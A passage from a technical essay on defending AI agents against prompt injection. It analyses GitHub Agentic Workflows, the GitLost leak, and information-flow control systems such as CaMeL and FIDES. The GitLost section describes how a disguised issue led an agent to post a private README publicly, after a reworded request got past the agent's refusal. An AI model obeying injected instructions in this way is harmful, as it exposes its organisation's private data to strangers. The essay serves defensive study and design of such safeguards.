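6. After the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the request against the maintainers' limits and removes unwanted links and anything it recognises as a credential. A second language model looks for threats and can stop the whole workflow.
7. A separate job, which has permission to comment, posts what is left.

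The agent only proposes a write, so GitHub can inspect the finished text before anyone else sees it. This is an advantage over Notion AI, which saved its edit before asking the user.

Coding agents need compilers and other programs, and a bare container would have to download them again, which would mean permitting more network destinations. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent see the host machine's files, mostly read-only, and covers selected folders with empty ones to hide credentials.

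This design should defeat all three of Guan's attacks in their published form, because an agent that cannot read credentials cannot put them in a comment, however it encodes its text. But the agent can still read repositories, some of which may be private.

### Limits on type, number and target

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (working draft, 1 October 2026) describes what the maintainers can restrict in steps 5 to 7.

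They choose the types of write, such as adding a comment or creating an issue. The job that applies the writes should receive only the permissions those types require, so a job that creates issues cannot change code.

They also cap the number of writes, so a hijacked agent can't flood a project with hundreds of issues in one run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives a default limit of one new issue per run, which a project can raise.

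The third limit is on where the agent can write. By default, a write such as a comment goes to the issue or pull request that started the workflow, and the system takes the issue or pull request number from GitHub's record of the event, not from the agent. Maintainers can instead set a fixed target or use a wildcard that lets the agent choose. Writing to a different repository requires explicit permission.

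The default target prevents a hijacked agent from posting throughout the project, but it is a poor defence against data theft, because if an attacker's issue starts the workflow, the comment goes to that issue.

GitHub acknowledges in the specification that an agent could still write something plausible but inappropriate while staying within its limits, and suggests monitoring and periodic review. These can help stop repeated spam, but a private document may already have been copied by the time anyone reviews the comment.

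The protections differ in whether they rely on a model:

| Protection | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot change GitHub directly | Code: its access is read-only |
| The agent cannot contact unlisted sites | Code: the firewall checks the destination |
| Writes stay within the permitted types, number and targets | Code: a separate job checks each proposal |
| Comments do not contain credentials | Code, for credentials it can recognise |
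| The agent ignores instructions in an issue | The agent's model |
| Suspicious proposals do not go ahead | A second model reaches the verdict, and code enforces it |

The second model normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, with a different prompt. It receives the proposed writes and the workflow's original context but cannot access the live repositories. If a proposed comment quotes a paragraph from a private file, the model cannot look up the paragraph's source.

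Even the guarantees in code depend on the configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they do not cover write permissions a project grants directly or custom jobs it adds.

### The path in GitLost

Sasi Levi of Noma Security published the attack on 6 July 2026 under the name GitLost. The workflow in the demonstration started whenever someone assigned an issue. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and reply with a comment. As Levi describes it, the data took this path:

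1. The attacker filed an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a vice-president of sales who had just met a customer, but it contained instructions for the agent.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent read the issue and fetched the README files of two repositories, one public and one private.
4. The agent asked to post a comment containing both.
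5. The comment appeared on the public issue, where anyone could read it.

Noma used its own repositories for the test, and no real organisation lost data. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the agent refused the request when it stood alone but complied after Noma added one word that made it look like part of the current task. Noma found this word by trying variations. An attacker could do the same in a test repository, where the failed attempts would not alert the victim, and then use the version that worked.

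Most of GitHub's layers did not need to fail for this to happen. Compared with the published design, the attack would have met them as follows:

| Layer | Effect on GitLost |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | None, because the agent only needed to read files and propose a comment |
| No credentials in the agent's container | None, because the gateway could use the access token on the agent's behalf |
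| Firewall | None, because the attack contacted no outside site |
| Limits on writes | None, because one comment on the issue that started the workflow was within them |
| Removal of credentials | None for ordinary prose |
| Second model | It either was not running or let the comment through |
| The agent's own refusals | They stopped the first wording but not the revised one |

The layers checked each action separately. The maintainers had allowed the agent to read a private repository and to comment on a public issue, and nothing stopped it from posting what it had read in a comment. Invariant Labs' 2025 attack on GitHub's connector exploited the same combination of permissions, but that setup had no separate job that could have inspected the text before it was posted.

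Willison's trifecta identifies the danger if a public comment counts as external communication. The workflow read strangers' issues, had access to private code and could publish text. Someone who looked only at the firewall could easily conclude that the workflow could no longer communicate externally.

### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* and Noma both call GitLost a critical vulnerability in Agentic Workflows. Expert Insights instead blames a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could get past with the right wording.

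The case for misconfiguration is strong. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow cannot read other repositories unless someone creates an access token that covers them and adds it to the workflow. The attack required the organisation to have supplied such a token and allowed public comments. Levi's claim that an attacker needed only to open an issue in a public repository of an organisation that uses Agentic Workflows, and wait, is therefore too broad. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi also emphasises the agent's access to repositories that the attacker cannot open.

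But GitHub supports reading across repositories, and some of its customers want it. GitHub documents a setting, "allowed-repos", that limits which repositories the agent can read, but it defaults to "all" if a project sets only a minimum trust level for authors. The token's permissions are then the main limit, so a maintainer who reuses a token made for another job may give the agent far more access than it needs.

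GitHub had already warned in March that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. It promised controls "in the coming months" that would distinguish public from private repositories. It had dealt with the agent's credentials, but not yet with text from private repositories.

GitHub does not seem to have answered Noma publicly. The Next Web reported in July that the company had not responded to The Register. It also wrote that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, and that the flaw had no fix in code. The latter is fair if the flaw is the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, but code can stop an agent that has read something private from publishing a comment, even if the model has been fooled.

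GitHub's documentation describes several controls that bear on the attack. One limits where an agent can write based on which repositories it can read. In GitHub's examples, an agent limited to public repositories can write to any configured destination, while an agent that reads named private repositories can write only to those. Under the second configuration, the agent in the attack could not have posted its comment on the public issue. The project's public code also contains a setting that exempts a workflow from restrictions on moving data from private to public places. Strict mode rejects the blanket version of this exemption, which suggests that GitHub now treats such flows as ones to block unless a project explicitly allows them.

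Another control filters the agent's input by author. For public repositories, GitHub automatically requires "approved" content. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* defines this as content from owners, members and collaborators, which excludes a stranger's issue. GitLost worked anyway. The filter may have been off or not yet in place, the account that filed the test issue may have counted as trusted, or the issue's text may have reached the agent with the event that started the job instead of through the filtered tools.

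Agentic Workflows left public preview on 28 October 2026. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the release added enclaves, which are isolated areas meant to prevent leaks when a workflow spans several repositories. Workflow authors can also require a person to approve a run's proposed writes before the write job starts.

"Misconfiguration" describes the demonstration better than "vulnerability", since the default settings would not have given the agent the private file. Still, GitHub designed the system assuming the agent is hostile, and the system already rejects some dangerous configurations before the agent runs. It could also reject those that let an agent both read private data and write publicly. The compiler may not be able to determine everything a token can open, but the gateway handles the agent's requests to GitHub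 and could record when the agent reads a private repository.

### What an issue-triage team could give up

Suppose a company develops an app in a public repository and keeps its server code in a private one. Three employees sort the incoming issues and want an agent to label each issue, ask for missing details, point out duplicates and, when a crash seems to come from the server, find the likely cause in the private code.

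The team can break GitLost's path by narrowing what the agent reads, making its output private or having a person review its comments.

**Narrower read access.** The team removes the token for other repositories and sets "allowed-repos" to the public repository alone. A malicious issue can still fool the agent, which might then post something silly, but the agent can reveal only information that was already public. It can still label issues, ask questions and find public duplicates. It can no longer trace a crash into the server code, so an employee has to do that.

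The setting prevents this kind of leak only if it is narrow enough. GitHub's example of automated maintenance uses a pattern that allows every repository in one organisation. This keeps the agent out of other organisations' code, but GitLost's public and private repositories belonged to the same organisation, so copying the example would not have stopped the leak.

Other teams would lose more because their workflows need access to more than one repository. When GitHub (2026) opened the public preview in June, it quoted an executive at Carvana, an online car dealer, who valued being able to make changes across several repositories. GitHub also describes how the team behind Aspire, a set of developer tools, turns finished product changes into draft documentation in another repository, where experts review the drafts. But the Aspire workflow starts from changes that the team has already accepted,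 so a stranger has much less opportunity to give it instructions.

The triage team could instead use the author filter to hide strangers' text from the agent, as GitHub Next's example triage workflow does. But like the connector's lockdown mode, the filter would hide most of the reports that a public app's team needs to sort.

**Private output.** The agent can keep reading the server code if it writes its findings to a private repository instead of replying in public. The safe-outputs settings allow this, although GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* says writing to another repository needs its own authentication. The attacker cannot read the findings unless someone shares them or gives outsiders access to that repository.

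The customer who reported the crash then hears nothing until an employee writes back, and the team has to track each problem in two places. The agent could still add public labels from a short fixed list. Like the support agent's fixed replies, these labels could leak data only slowly.

Private output can also carry injected instructions to a second agent, as in the example of the suppliers' bids. GitHub's filter wouldn't catch them, because it treats everything in a private repository as approved. The company would therefore need to prevent any agent that can publish from reading that repository.

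**Human review of comments.** The team can let the agent read private code and draft public replies, but require approval before the write job starts. This option preserves the most functions, and an employee could catch a private README in a reply about a crash. A volunteer who helps with the public app might miss it, because they may never have seen the company's private repositories and technical documentation looks much the same whichever repository it came from. It would help to show reviewers, next to each draft, which repositories the agent read.

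Review also has the same drawbacks as in the support-ticket example, where customers wait for replies and reviewers may stop reading carefully after many drafts. GitHub objects in the safe-outputs specification that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation.

Narrower read access is the best first choice for this team because code enforces it, nobody has to recognise private text, and most triage work does not need the server code. If the team also wants help with server crashes, it can run a second workflow that reads the private code and writes only to a private repository. Rojas gives a default spending cap of $10 per run, so running both workflows on an issue would cost at most $20. An employee would still decide what to tell the customer about the cause of a crash.

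## CaMeL and FIDES: keeping communication but tracking where data may go

Blocking an agent's public replies also blocks the many that contain nothing private. The main alternative is to check each write and allow it only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to see the data in it. In GitLost, GitHub's staged writes checked a comment's type and target but not where its text came from. Invariant Labs' one-repository rule would stop that leak, but it would also block access to every other repository.

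Checking writes this way is a form of information-flow control. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced privacy mechanism. It is the only one in their survey that covers leaks from combining several pieces of data as well as inferences drawn over a series of requests.

### The confinement problem

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let an untrusted program work on private data and be sure it won't pass the data to anyone else. Closing the program's obvious connections isn't enough, because a paid service could still hide a customer's data in the bill, which the service's owner is allowed to see, or signal the data by varying how heavily it uses the computer.

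David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a partial answer for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Their model gives every file a secrecy level, and a program that has read a secret file may not write to a less secret place. The rule applies even to a program run by a trustworthy officer, because the program could contain hidden malicious code. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) pairs this rule with its counterpart, the Biba model, which prevents untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input.

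The lethal trifecta is a case of the confinement problem. The agent is the untrusted program, because an injection may control it. The private data is the secret file, and external communication is the write to a less secret place. Removing communication forbids all such writes, while the Bell–LaPadula rule lets the agent keep writing to places that are secret enough. Neither rule requires detecting whether an injection has succeeded.

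Systems for AI agents often label data with a list of permitted readers instead of a secrecy level. Data *d* may then go to place *p* only if readers(*p*) ⊆ readers(*d*), meaning that everyone who can read data at *p* is permitted to read *d*.

### How CaMeL runs a request

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies such checks to an agent. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a model that can use tools and a model that reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

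Suppose an engineer, Ana, asks an agent to post a summary of a private outage report to a support ticket. Only Ana and her colleague Ben may read the report. Both can read the ticket, but so can Carla, the customer who filed it.

1. The planning model receives Ana's request and descriptions of the tools. It sees neither the report nor the ticket, so their contents cannot influence its plan. It writes a short program:

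```
report = read_file("outage-report")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", report)
post_comment(ticket=482, text=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It records where the report came from and that only Ana and Ben may read it.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the report and writes the summary. The interpreter gives the summary the same reader list, because the summary depends on the report.
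4. Before running the last line, the interpreter compares that list with the ticket's readers. Carla is not on the list, so the interpreter blocks the comment.

If the report contained an injection, the quarantined model might write a false summary, but it could not email the report to a stranger, because the program has no line that sends email. If only Ana and Ben could read the ticket, the agent would post the comment without anyone's approval, whereas a read-only agent could not post it.

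The drawback is that the planning model has to write the whole program before the agent reads the data. The program can include branches, such as one for billing complaints and one for outages, and untrusted text can affect which branch runs. But if Ana asks the agent to do whatever the ticket requests, the planning model can't write a branch for every possible request.

### How labels spread in FIDES

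Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible, because its planner chooses each step after the previous one has finished. FIDES labels every message and tool result to show whether the data is trusted and who may read it (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When data is combined, its labels are combined too. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. If either file is untrusted, so is the text. An output gets the combined label of everything in the model's context window, because FIDES does not try to determine which parts the model used.

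If the planner opened Ana's report, the planner's whole context would become readable only by Ana and Ben. The report quotes error messages from customers, so the context would also become untrusted, and FIDES could block most of the agent's later actions. To avoid this, FIDES stores the report in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable, receives the name of a second variable, and requests a comment containing that second variable.

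FIDES can then apply two checks. The first passes if the decision to comment came from a trusted context, which it did, because the planner has seen only Ana's request and some variable names. The second passes if everyone who can read the ticket is allowed to read the summary. Carla can read the ticket but isn't allowed to read the summary, so a policy that requires both checks to pass blocks the comment.

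A follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), uses a looser policy that needs only one of the two checks to pass. The comment then goes out, because a request from Ana herself counts as a deliberate release. This policy still stops an attacker from sending the report to Carla, but it does not help if Ana has forgotten that customers can read the ticket.

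FIDES can also handle some requests that depend on what the data contains. If Ana asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested in her email, the planner can have the quarantined model check for such a request and return only yes or no. An injection can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions to the planner. The quarantined model then puts the meeting's details into a variable for the calendar tool.

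### Simpler designs without reader lists

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to stop untrusted text from triggering harmful actions. CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection might still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
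| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | The content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | The answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools and another reads untrusted text | The text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading untrusted text | The data that the program handles |
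| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query itself |

Some of these are much easier to build than CaMeL. An action selector would suit a support chatbot that only needs to send customers a link to their last order or to the password settings. But the patterns mainly restrict which actions an agent takes, not who can read the results. An agent that planned to summarise the outage report and post the summary to the ticket would still do so, and Carla would read it, unless the system also checked a reader list.

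### Task completion in 2025

The developers of both systems tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Costa and colleagues used 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two models.

| System and model | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
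|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.4% | 52.8% | 48.6% |
| CaMeL, o4-mini-high | 81.4% | 74.3% | 62.5% | 68.6% |

The CaMeL rows are not directly comparable with the others, because the models differ and CaMeL's percentages appear to come from runs that included attacks.

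Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Much of the gap arose because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Other tasks failed by design, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an injection works. CaMeL's results varied even more between models, from 1.4% to 74.3% of travel tasks.

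Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with label checks on. CaMeL stopped all 963 attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and all but one with o4-mini-high.

The FIDES result depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted could succeed.

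Both systems have overhead. Each question to FIDES' quarantined model adds a turn, which takes time and tokens, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to make this efficient.

### Counting approvals as a cost

Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair to label systems. The ordinary agent in the benchmark acts without approval, but real products often ask users to approve consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted how many tasks each agent could finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3%. An agent with label checks, which asked only when a check failed, finished 35.5%, and FIDES finished 50.1%.

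The paper's own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by giving the planner the labels and rules, so that it could avoid steps that would later get it blocked. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

This is a good argument for using labels rather than routine approval, especially since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. But the same study casts doubt on Kolluri and colleagues' security results, which assume that a person would stop every malicious action that fails a check. People may be more careful when they are asked less often, but they will still approve some malicious actions.

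### Two successors from 2026

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, in which the agent writes programs in Scala and a compiler checks them before they run. Private files arrive in a sealed wrapper. A program can transform the contents only with functions that cannot write files, use the network or otherwise affect the outside world. A separate, trusted model can summarise the contents, but the summary stays sealed. Ana would see its text on her screen, while the agent's model would receive only asterisks and could not post the text to the ticket.

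The researchers tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, using both injections and direct requests from users for the secrets. In 131 trials per model, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret while the wrapper was on. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. With the wrapper, Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, both higher than without it. The labels were easy to get right, though, because all the secrets were in one folder.

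Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with which TACIT did far better on the travel tasks and somewhat worse on the Slack tasks. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, while CaMeL completed 81.4%. Writing Scala doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since three models did slightly better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls on a separate customer-service benchmark.

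Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that remember earlier work. It keeps the label on each stored result and shows the planner only a description of the result, so an injection stored during one task can't change the plan for a later one. Like CaMeL, it plans everything in advance, but it also checks the whole plan before running any of it. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with several linked requests. The label checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version.

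Most of SPA's loss came from the trust rule rather than the reader rule. Paying an invoice means using an account number that an outsider wrote, and a strict trust rule forbids that. A company worried only about data theft could enforce only the reader rule. Costa and colleagues note that this would not stop an injection from influencing the agent, but it would stop data from going directly to anyone not allowed to read it.

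The travel tasks in their benchmark suggest that such a check can have little effect on an agent's performance. The policy let many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as private data went only to permitted readers, and the ordinary agent did about as well with checks as without. But none of those tasks required sharing private data with someone who wasn't allowed to see it, so the reader check didn't need to block any of them.

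### Keeping the reader lists correct

A reader check depends on accurate lists of who may read each piece of data. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. If a list omits permitted readers, the agent refuses harmless requests, and if it includes people who shouldn't see the data, the data leaks even though the check works as designed.

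The destination's list is harder to maintain. For Ana's ticket, the system needs a record that Carla can read comments but perhaps not internal notes. Supabase's general database tool doesn't provide this information. Lists also change, such as when a manager shares an internal project plan with a supplier months after an agent edited it.

The software that displays a message can also send data to someone who is not a listed reader. A simple reader check would have allowed Copilot Cowork's Teams message, because its only listed reader was the user. Stopping that leak would have required either counting the server that hosted the message's images as a reader or removing the images.

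Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and an attacker had planted an injection in the database. The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its written instructions to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a user's request. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker.

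The researchers had turned off CaMeL's checks on where data may go, so the demonstration shows only that its protection of the plan failed. Their fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a larger test across several models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and not at all with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

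### When everything becomes private

Combining reader lists can only shorten them. If Ana's agent opens private files all morning, by the afternoon Ana may be the only person allowed to read its context, and the agent then can't post even a harmless remark to a shared ticket. Security researchers call this label creep. Hiding data in variables delays it. Starting a new session clears it, but the agent loses what it had learned in the old one.

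In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation without language models to estimate how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce the problem. They divided tasks of up to 20 tool calls among groups of agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that ended up with a sensitive label.

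Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of sensitive calls by about five percentage points over the best possible layout. Labels also spread less when there were more agents, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But more agents meant more connections to monitor, and even the best layout could not prevent the spread. The researchers conclude that a system also needs a safe way to relax labels.

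### Approving exceptions

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that once a reader check has blocked an action, no further reading can unblock it. Their system looks for an approved way around the block, such as removing customers' names with a trusted program or getting permission for one exact action. It can also avoid some blocks by having a temporary copy of the agent read a risky document and return only a value from a fixed list.

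Permission covers only the action as written and leaves the label unchanged, so a second comment on Ana's ticket would need its own permission. This is stricter than the "don't ask again" option in Claude Code. The approver can be a fixed rule, a person or another model. The system guarantees only that an authorised approver agreed to the release, and that approver can still make a bad decision. In the researchers' tests, the agent completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

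Before an action starts, APPA also checks what data the action will read. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A system that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call and detect the confidential data only after the email was sent.

Prudentia instead lets a user declare a piece of untrusted text safe. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions, but an injection the user overlooks can then influence all ten. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users remove secrecy labels this way, because whether private data should be shared depends on the recipient and the situation.

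### Leaks through yes-or-no choices

Suppose Ana's agent closes the ticket if the private report blames the customer's own software, and otherwise leaves it open. None of the report's text reaches Carla, but she can learn its conclusion from the ticket's status. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Lampson's service leaked data in much the same way, by varying how heavily it used the computer.

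A single choice between two actions reveals at most one bit. An injection can't easily get more out of FIDES as long as the planner receives only yes-or-no answers, because the planner determines which questions are asked. By contrast, an attacker could have used Hugging Face's download counts to learn a whole key. FIDES can leak more if Ana's own request repeats the choice many times, such as by closing or leaving open each of 200 tickets according to private records.

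SPA does track such choices, and its checks would reject a plan that changed a public ticket because of a private report. Costa and colleagues left this tracking out of FIDES because they considered it too restrictive. They write that in practice it would forbid any action with publicly visible effects after the agent had used a tool that could read secrets. That would come close to removing the agent's external communication as soon as it opened a private file.
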